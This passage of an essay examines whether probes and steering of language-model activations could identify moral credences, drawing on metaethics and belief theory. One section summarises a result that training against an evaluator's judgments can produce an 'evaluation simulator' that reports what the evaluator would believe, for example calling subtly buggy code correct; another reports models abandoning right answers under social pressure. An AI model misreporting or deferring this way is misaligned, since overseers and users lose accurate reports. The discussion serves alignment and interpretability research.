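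Other changes in a moral verdict are reasonable. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the good consequences, described the suffering vividly, or made the hostages the user's family. Most of these additions made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People in a small survey shifted in the same direction, but family ties affected them most, while consequences had the largest effect on most models. A credence about what one ought to do should respond to at least some of these considerations.

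Social pressure is a harder case, because an expert's opinion is some evidence even without an argument. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers. They then divided the rate at which the models corrected wrong answers by the rate at which they abandoned right ones. On factual questions this ratio averaged 1.58, so the models were more likely to follow good advice than bad. On moral questions from ETHICS it was 1.04, which Kim and Flanigan interpret as insensitivity to whether the pressure favoured the right answer.

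That interpretation is doubtful, because the models' initial answers to the moral questions were right only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. If the initial answers are unrelated to the labels, the "right" and "wrong" answers are arbitrary groups, and a model should abandon both equally often. The ratio would then be about 1 even for a model that could tell good moral advice from bad. The low accuracy is also strange, since Alizadeh and colleagues got 65% from a small base model on one part of the same test set. Other results are more informative. Misleading pressure changed 41.2% of the moral answers that the models initially gave with high confidence, compared with 19.3% of the factual ones.

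### From an internal score to a graded verdict

None of the studies reviewed here compares an internal score for a particular moral claim with how strongly the model endorses that claim. Two come close by changing activations and measuring a graded response.

Yu and colleagues steered models along a theme and measured their average questionnaire rating, weighted by the probability of each possible answer. This average does not separate confidence from the strength of a view. On a five-point scale, a model that always chose 3 would average 3, and so would a model that chose 1 half the time and 5 the other half. The same problem would affect a probe whose score rose with how bad an act is, because a credence measures how sure someone is of a claim. Someone can be certain that taking a pen from the office is slightly wrong and quite unsure whether eating meat is gravely wrong.

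Sauter and Schirmer steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for added context. They computed it by subtracting the model's activations on a plain dilemma from its activations on the version with context. Adding more of this direction made the model more likely to choose the rule-breaking option in 32 new dilemmas, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so. This is good evidence that something in the activations controls a graded moral choice. But they gave more weight to dilemmas where context had changed the model's choice most, so they built the direction partly from the behaviour it was supposed to influence. The direction also represents the effect of added context, not a judgement about any one act.

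Researchers could test this more directly by fitting a direction on uncontroversial claims and reading its score for disputed ones, such as the claim about meat. They would compare the scores with the probabilities the model states and with its choices at different stakes, then steer the score to see whether both change. They would not need to know whether eating meat is wrong, because the test compares the score only with the model's own answers and choices.

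## Whether such a state would settle what the model believes about morality

Suppose researchers find a state in a model that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria on factual sentences, and they get a value of 0.7 from it for "Eating meat is wrong." This would not by itself show that the model is fairly confident that eating meat is wrong. On moral matters, the state might record public opinion. And on some views of morality and of belief, even a state that recorded the model's own verdict would not be a moral belief.

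### Nothing to check the reading against

Many people think bats are blind, but zoologists have established that they can see, so a researcher can use claims about bats to test whether a direction follows truth or common opinion. The same test for morality would require a list of moral claims that most people accept but that are false, and anyone who draws up such a list takes a moral stance. Suppose most people in a survey say that eating meat is fine, while the probe assigns 0.7 to the claim that it is wrong. A vegetarian researcher could conclude that the direction follows truth over common opinion, while a colleague who eats meat could count the same result as an error. No further experiment on the model would show which of them is right about meat.

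Calibration raises the same difficulty, because nobody can count how many of the disputed moral claims with readings near 0.7 are true.

Herrmann and Levinstein note that someone interpreting an unknown language starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before turning to harder ones, such as monetary policy. Researchers could similarly start with easy cases and try several ways of moving from them to the claim about meat.

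The simplest test of a probe on morality uses claims that almost nobody disputes, such as that torturing animals for fun is wrong. A high score would not show whether the probe tracks moral truth or common opinion, because the two presumably coincide on such claims. Adding more claims of this kind would not change that.

Testing the state on unfamiliar moral claims helps a little. Probably nobody has considered whether it is wrong to break a promise to feed a neighbour's newts in order to finish a jigsaw, though most people would say that it is. If the state represented this claim as true, that would suggest it does more than store opinions from the training text, but it could still track what people would say if asked.

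Researchers could also test the scale on moral claims that depend on a known chance. Suppose a stand holds ten identical umbrellas. Three belong to Sam and seven to strangers, and Sam takes one at random. The reading for "Sam ought to give this umbrella back" should be 0.7. If it is, the scale works for at least some sentences about what people ought to do. But the uncertainty here is about who owns the umbrella. People can agree on all the facts about meat and still be unsure whether eating it is wrong, and there is no known chance to compare that uncertainty with.

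Coherence needs no labels, but it cannot separate a credence from a record of how many people hold a view. Suppose everyone in a population takes a consistent side on every claim, and let s(A) be the share who accept claim A. Everyone accepts either A or its negation and nobody accepts both, so

s(A) + s(not A) = 1.

Suppose s(A) is the share of authors in the training text who accept A. Anyone who accepts "A and B" also accepts A, so s(A and B) is never higher than s(A). These shares obey all the rules of probability. The counterpart to learning from evidence is s(A and B) / s(B), the share who accept A among those who accept B. A reading of 0.7 that passed every coherence test could therefore mean that 70% of those authors thought that eating meat was wrong.

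A coherence test can at least detect a state that records only which side has the majority. Suppose Ann and Bo, but not Cy, think that causing needless suffering is wrong, and Bo and Cy, but not Ann, think that eating meat causes needless suffering. Only Bo concludes that eating meat is wrong. A state that recorded majority verdicts would be near 1 for both premises and near 0 for the conclusion. Those values are incoherent, because credences of 0.95 in both premises require a credence of at least 0.90 in the conclusion.

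The most promising option is to take a direction that researchers have validated on factual claims and apply it to moral ones. This requires no moral labels, and probes fitted on factual sentences transfer to uncontroversial moral sentences. Researchers could first use misconceptions to check that the direction tracks the model's own judgment when most people disagree with it. If it did so for misconceptions about bats, history and medicine, it would be odd for it to track common opinion on whether eating meat is wrong.

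This reply also corrects part of the missing-label argument, because the researchers want to know what the model believes, not whether eating meat is wrong. They label factual sentences true or false only because a capable model presumably believes most well-known truths. If the model marks the sentences it accepts in the same way on every subject, its mark on a moral sentence shows whether it accepts that sentence, and the vegetarian and the colleague can agree on what the model believes.

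However, a direction that tracks truth in factual sentences may not do so in moral ones. Ying and colleagues found directions that worked for one kind of truth and hardly at all for others, so the model may have a separate way of marking moral sentences, which the factual direction would partly miss. Keeping track of who thinks what is also most useful to a model when claims are disputed. Success on facts makes the moral reading more credible, but the direction still needs to be tested on moral sentences.

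One such test would replace accuracy with reasonableness. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring only that a model's beliefs be well supported by its evidence, but they reject this for facts because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. David Lewis proposed a similar rule for interpreting people, which is to attribute to them even the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training. For moral claims, reasonableness is easier to test than accuracy. If a model's reading rose because of an argument about animal suffering, and the model then learns that the argument relied on invented statistics, vegetarians and meat-eaters can agree that the reading should fall.

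### Honest agents and evaluation simulators

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that one broad class of training methods cannot guarantee that a model will say what it believes. Developers might hope to use such training instead of probes. The problem comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu, who asked in 2021 how to train an AI system to report what it knows even about things its developers cannot observe.

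Friedl and colleagues represent the world as variables linked by cause and effect, and ask the agent for the value of one of them. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a 99% accurate linesman will occasionally make a false call, which is honest but not truthful.

During training, an evaluator gives a reward of 1 when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's own best guess about Y, and 0 otherwise. This can produce an "evaluation simulator", an agent that reports what the evaluator would think. For example, suppose an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, with an engineer as the evaluator. If the engineer judges every training example correctly, an honest agent and a simulator give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only later, on code with a bug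 too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest agent that spots the bug will report it, while the simulator will call the code correct.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any one of the agents that perform optimally in training, then it may produce the simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that performs optimally under all changes to its environment is a simulator, because simulating the evaluator earns the most reward.

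The proofs rely on the substantial assumptions that the feedback depends only on what the agent does, not on its internal states, that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The result about predictable mistakes also assumes that answers affect nothing except the reward. The result for a perfect evaluator shows only what may happen. Real training methods probably favour some agents over others, perhaps those that are simpler or easier to reach from the starting point, and nobody knows whether that favours honesty.

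The theorems do not apply to probes, which read activations instead of relying on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work. Fitting a probe has a similar weakness, since a direction for the labellers' opinions can fit the labels just as well as a direction for truth. But researchers can still steer the model along each direction, and the theorems include no equivalent of this step.

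Even a training method that solved the problem would not produce a credence. By this definition of honesty, an agent should answer "wrong" whether its credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.7 or 0.99.

Morality may also not fit the framework. If there are moral facts and the wrongness of eating meat is one of the variables, then raters who share a moral blind spot make the kind of predictable mistake that leads training to reward simulating them. A very capable assistant would learn to give the raters' moral verdicts, whatever its own were. If there are no moral facts, the variable has no value for the raters to be mistaken about, so the theorems do not apply. The result is therefore a good reason not to treat a trained model's moral statements as reports of its beliefs, but it does not settle what a probe could find.

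### Being wrong and being called wrong

"This is wrong" and "most people call this wrong" are different claims, even if a model's training text makes them hard to tell apart. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* gives two standard arguments against similarly confusing the claim that stealing is wrong with the claim that the speaker disapproves of stealing. A psychoanalyst or a brain scan could give you reasons to believe that you disapprove of stealing, but not reasons to believe that stealing is wrong. And someone can deny that stealing is wrong without denying that you disapprove of it.

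Both arguments also apply to public opinion. A survey can show what most people call wrong, while facts about suffering are relevant to what is wrong. Two people can also accept the same survey and disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. A test could therefore vary the survey results and the relevant facts separately.

Suppose the prompt describes a restaurant that displays octopuses in small glass jars on its tables. Versions of the prompt differ in whether the octopuses are alive and in constant pain or are lifelike models, and in whether 90% or 10% of the town's residents call the practice wrong. In every version, the residents have never checked whether the octopuses are alive. Researchers then read the state for two sentences. The numbers are invented, but they show the pattern to expect if the model distinguishes the two claims.

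| Octopuses | Residents who call it wrong | "This practice is wrong" | "Most residents call this practice wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive and in pain | 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Alive and in pain | 10% | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Lifelike models | 90% | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Lifelike models | 10% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Once the prompt gives the survey result, learning about the octopuses should not change the reading for what residents say. The reading for "This practice is wrong" should depend mostly on the octopuses, and slightly on the survey because other people's opinions are some evidence. If it followed the last column instead, the state would be recording opinion. Researchers could add a third sentence, that an assistant should tell users the practice is wrong, to check whether the state tracks what post-training rewarded the model for saying.

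Researchers can also test this by steering the model. If the model uses the state for "This practice is wrong" as a moral verdict, raising that state should make it advise the restaurant to stop without changing its prediction of the survey result. If only the prediction changes, the state represents people's opinions about the practice.

A state could pass both checks and still track what well-informed people would say is wrong, rather than wrongness itself. This possibility is much harder to exclude, and some philosophers think that wrongness is closely tied to what suitably improved people would object to. But ruling out that the state tracks people's actual opinions would still be progress, and researchers could do so without deciding whether eating meat is wrong.

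The researchers' categories may also not match the model's. Friedman and Duede point out that probes on the Othello network gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled squares by the colour of the disc or by whether the disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. A model might sort acts by whether they would attract blame or break a rule, and have no category that closely matches "wrong". Researchers should therefore fit probes for several such categories and compare how well each predicts the model's advice.

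### If moral judgements are partly desires

The tests on facts are meant to find a state that marks sentences as true. In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002), the philosopher Michael Smith explains why a moral judgement may need more than that. Moral and other evaluative judgements resemble beliefs, because people hold them with more or less confidence and with better or worse justification. They also resemble desires, because a rational person who judges an act desirable can be moved to do it without a further desire to do whatever they value. Cognitivists, who think these judgements are beliefs, have to explain how they motivate people. Noncognitivists, who treat them as attitudes such as disapproval, have to explain how people can be more or less confident in them.

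If noncognitivists are right, a model could mark "Eating meat is wrong" exactly as it marks true sentences without making a moral judgement, because the mark might not incline it to do anything. To test for motivation, researchers could ask the model, without mentioning ethics, to plan a menu, then strengthen the state and check whether meat disappears from the menu. The result would be hard to interpret in an assistant, because post-training may have given it a general tendency to avoid whatever it marks as wrong. That tendency could be the further desire that Smith thinks a moral judgement does not need in order to motivate.

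Smith argues that noncognitivists cannot account for confidence. Lenman (2003) sets out the argument in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, a review of Smith's paper. Moral judgements vary in certitude (how sure someone is), importance (how much they think is at stake) and robustness (how well their confidence withstands new information). Desires seem to vary only in strength and in stability over time. If strength represents certitude, nothing is left to represent importance.

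Noncognitivists could represent both certitude and importance by saying that to value something is to desire to desire it. Certitude would be the strength of the outer desire, and importance the strength of the inner one. Smith objects that these could just as well be reversed. The proposal also gives the wrong results for motivation. The person actually has only the outer desire, so a strong outer desire would always outweigh a weak one, however much was at stake.

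Either certitude or importance can decide which of two moral beliefs motivates someone more. Suppose that motivation is certitude multiplied by importance, and someone is 90% sure that a certain lie is wrong and gives it an importance of 1. If they are only 10% sure that eating meat is wrong but give it an importance of 20, they are more motivated to avoid meat, by 2 to 0.9. If they give it an importance of 5, they are more motivated to avoid the lie, by 0.9 to 0.5. To call a probe's 0.7 a credence, researchers would therefore have to find a second state for importance and show that the two states can vary independently.

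Lenman replies that noncognitivists can find both certitude and importance in a person's thoughts about an improved version of themselves, for example one who is cleverer and fully informed. Certitude is how confident I am that my improved self would want me to give up meat, and importance is how strongly I think that self would want it. The account remains noncognitivist because it also requires a desire to do what the improved self would want. On this view, researchers should look for an ordinary credence about what an improved self would want, together with a desire to do it.

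Beddor thinks accounts of this kind misdescribe doubt. For example, Ava, who has just written a paper against eating meat, can coherently think that her view might be mistaken even if it would survive every such improvement. But on Lenman's account, she would be worrying that her improved self might not want what it wants.

Building on work by Allan Gibbard and Andrew Sepielli, Beddor proposes that to judge an act wrong is to plan to blame people for it. Certitude is how firmly someone plans to blame, and importance is how severe the blame would be. Someone confident that eating meat is slightly wrong firmly plans to blame meat-eaters mildly, while someone who half believes that it is very wrong has a weaker plan to blame them harshly.

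Plans suit this purpose better than desires because they share some of the logic of belief. It is normal to have conflicting desires, but it is incoherent to plan both to spend the afternoon at the library and to stay at home. Beddor offers two accounts of what a degree of planning is. On the first, to plan to degree 0.8 to blame meat-eaters is to have a credence of 0.8 that one will blame them, where this credence also guides action. On the second, it is to manifest the dispositions that make up the plan in 80% of some relevant range of cases. Simon Goldstein has argued that these proportions should obey the probability axioms in a rational agent, which would explain why moral credences follow the same rules as ordinary ones.

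For a reading of 0.7, researchers following this proposal would look for a state that leads the model to criticise meat-eating in about 70% of suitable cases, and another that controls how harsh the criticism is. They could run the model thousands of times to measure how often it criticises, which no one can do with a person. But developers train assistants not to lecture users, so a model with a strong moral view might almost never criticise anyone. Researchers would therefore need cases where nothing discourages criticism, such as marking an anonymous essay.

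*Attitudinal ambivalence* proposes that moral uncertainty is the degree to which someone has opposing attitudes to the same thing. On this view, researchers would look for two states in a model, one for and one against eating meat. A probe that measured only the difference between them could give the same score to a model in which both were strong and a model in which both were weak.

Shiller argues in *The Problem of Other Attitudes* that uncertainty is only one case of a wider problem for noncognitivists. People also hope that they did the right thing, wish that paying a ransom were permissible, and suppose for the sake of argument that some vile principle is true. Noncognitivists have to explain all these attitudes and why each has an ordinary counterpart, so an account that works only for doubt is of limited value. For example, Michael Ridge treats some moral doubt as indifference, or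 not feeling strongly either way, but indifference cannot explain moral hope.

In *The Unity of Moral Attitudes*, Shiller suggests that moral judgements use the same mental structures as beliefs but contain a concept, such as "wrong", whose function is to influence action rather than to represent anything. "Wrong" can combine with "not" and "if", and can occur in hopes and doubts, because it has the right form, just as Lewis Carroll's line about "slithy toves" has the grammar of an English sentence although several of its words have no established meaning. All these attitudes are moral because they contain the same concept. Shiller speculates that moral judgements evolved from beliefs about social rules and kept their structure while acquiring a new function.

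On this view, it would be unsurprising for a probe to find a truth-like mark on moral sentences even if there are no moral facts. If moral judgements use the same machinery as beliefs, a direction fitted on factual sentences could well transfer to moral ones, so the transfer is not evidence against noncognitivism. To test the view, researchers would look for a reusable component for "wrong" that appears in judgements, suppositions and questions, but pushes the model towards action only in plain judgements such as "Eating meat is wrong". They could steer that component in "Suppose eating meat is wrong" and in "Eating meat is wrong", then compare the effects on a menu the model writes.

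Wolfgang Schwarz would also start with a structure that looks like belief. His blog post *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty* criticises a later proposal by Beddor, which says that what people think they ought to do depends on their beliefs about the world and their actual preferences. This would mean that people who knew their own beliefs and preferences could never be morally unsure, which seems wrong. Schwarz's hunch is that we should first model people as having genuine credences in combinations of descriptive and moral claims, and only then explain how to interpret the model in a world without moral facts.

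Suppose a language model has a credence of 0.875 that farm animals suffer and a credence of 0.8 that, if they do, their suffering makes eating meat wrong. If it thinks nothing else could make eating meat wrong, its credence that it is wrong should be

0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7.

Conclusive evidence of suffering should raise the reading only to 0.8, because the remaining doubt is about moral standards. On Schwarz's approach, we should therefore look for the same state a cognitivist would, a credence that combines with credences about facts. This approach still leaves a difficult task, and Schwarz asks whether anyone has attempted it.

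A noncognitivist can therefore accept that a model has a state that comes in degrees, obeys the probability axioms and responds to reasons, and can call it a moral credence. Ridge, for instance, tries to explain degrees of confidence within noncognitivism while keeping them distinct from importance and robustness, although *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* argues that his solution faces severe difficulties. Responding to reasons would not show that the state is a belief in the cognitivist's sense. Beddor notes in *Noncognitivism and Epistemic Evaluations* that people assess moral beliefs, but not desires, as justified or unjustified, and that noncognitivists need to explain this too. The earlier bakery test, which separates beliefs from desires by changing the evidence, cannot decide between cognitivism and noncognitivism when the sentence is moral.

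### When the state and the conduct disagree

The remaining dispute is about belief in general. The table applies representationalism, functionalism and dispositionalism to a model with a reading of 0.7 for "Eating meat is wrong". Its last column concerns Schwitzgebel's belief*, which does not require conscious experience.

| Case | Representationalism | Functionalism | Dispositionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
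| The state reads 0.7, and the model talks and acts accordingly. | The model has the credence. | The model has the credence if the state helps to cause the conduct. | The model has the credence because of its conduct. |
| The state reads 0.7, but the model talks and acts as though eating meat were plainly fine. | The model has the credence if the state still does enough in its reasoning. Something else explains the conduct. | The verdict depends on whether the missing effects are essential to the role. | The model lacks the credence, or is an in-between case if its conduct is mixed. |
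| The state reads 0.7 but affects nothing. | The model carries the information but does not have the credence. | The model does not have the credence. | The model does not have the credence. |
| The model acts as if its credence were 0.7, but no single state corresponds to it. | The model does not have the credence, unless researchers have missed the representation. | The model has the credence if several states together play the role. | The model has the credence. |

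The views differ only on the second and fourth cases, and the second is the more likely of the two for an assistant whose developers shape what it says about controversial topics.

A representationalist can reply that behavior has many causes. A waiter who thinks that eating meat is wrong may recommend the steak every night because the restaurant requires it. His belief still helps explain why he resigns when a vegetarian restaurant offers him a job. A state in a model could help explain its behavior in the same way if it predicted what the model would do after developers removed the training that makes it agreeable. *Against dispositionalism* supports this reply with a theory that beliefs are relations to structured representations, and that these relations count as beliefs because of how people acquire, store and change them. By that standard, a state that grew stronger in response to good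 arguments and lasted could be a belief even if it seldom affected the model's answers.

A functionalist can reply that the answer depends on why the state doesn't affect the model's advice about meat. If the state normally shapes advice and a separate mechanism suppresses its influence on this topic, it still has the role of a belief, just as a painkiller can stop someone limping without healing the leg. If the state never shapes advice on any moral topic, it lacks an important part of that role. Researchers could find out which is true by disabling the suspected mechanism, but this would resolve the conflict only if functionalists agreed on which effects matter.

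A dispositionalist can accept much of this. The waiter's disposition to resign is part of his dispositional profile, so dispositionalists need not judge him by his recommendations alone. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely affirm that all races are equally intelligent but often act as though they were not. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't, and that one should describe their dispositions in more detail instead. For the model, that would mean reporting the topics and settings in which it treats eating meat as wrong. If there are none, a dispositionalist will ask what we add to the reading by saying that the model "believes" eating meat is wrong.

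Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, adds a practical argument for a demanding notion of belief. He thinks such a notion directs attention to what matters most, which is how people live. Under it, someone who agrees that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid, but does not treat them that way, should not get full credit for believing it. If an inner state were enough for belief, a developer could say that its model believes cruelty is wrong even while the model helped users to be cruel.

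*Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) also argues that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how minds work inside. They have to say which of a huge number of nearly redundant representations a person stores. A probe will return a score for "Eating meat is wrong", for "Eating beef is wrong" and for "Eating beef on a Tuesday is wrong", but the model probably does not store a separate belief for each. Representationalists also have to say which representation governs a particular action, and how to describe beliefs that change gradually. Researchers can measure gradual change in a model's activations, so the last problem may be less serious for models than for people.

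In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could point to the structure someone has when they believe, for example, that their daughter is at school. Finding a state in a language model that passed every test on facts would come close to such a discovery. But researchers would recognise the structure partly by its ability to predict what the model says and does, and in the conflict case the reading for the moral claim about meat fails to predict this. A dispositionalist could therefore accept the discovery for facts and still reject it for the moral claim.
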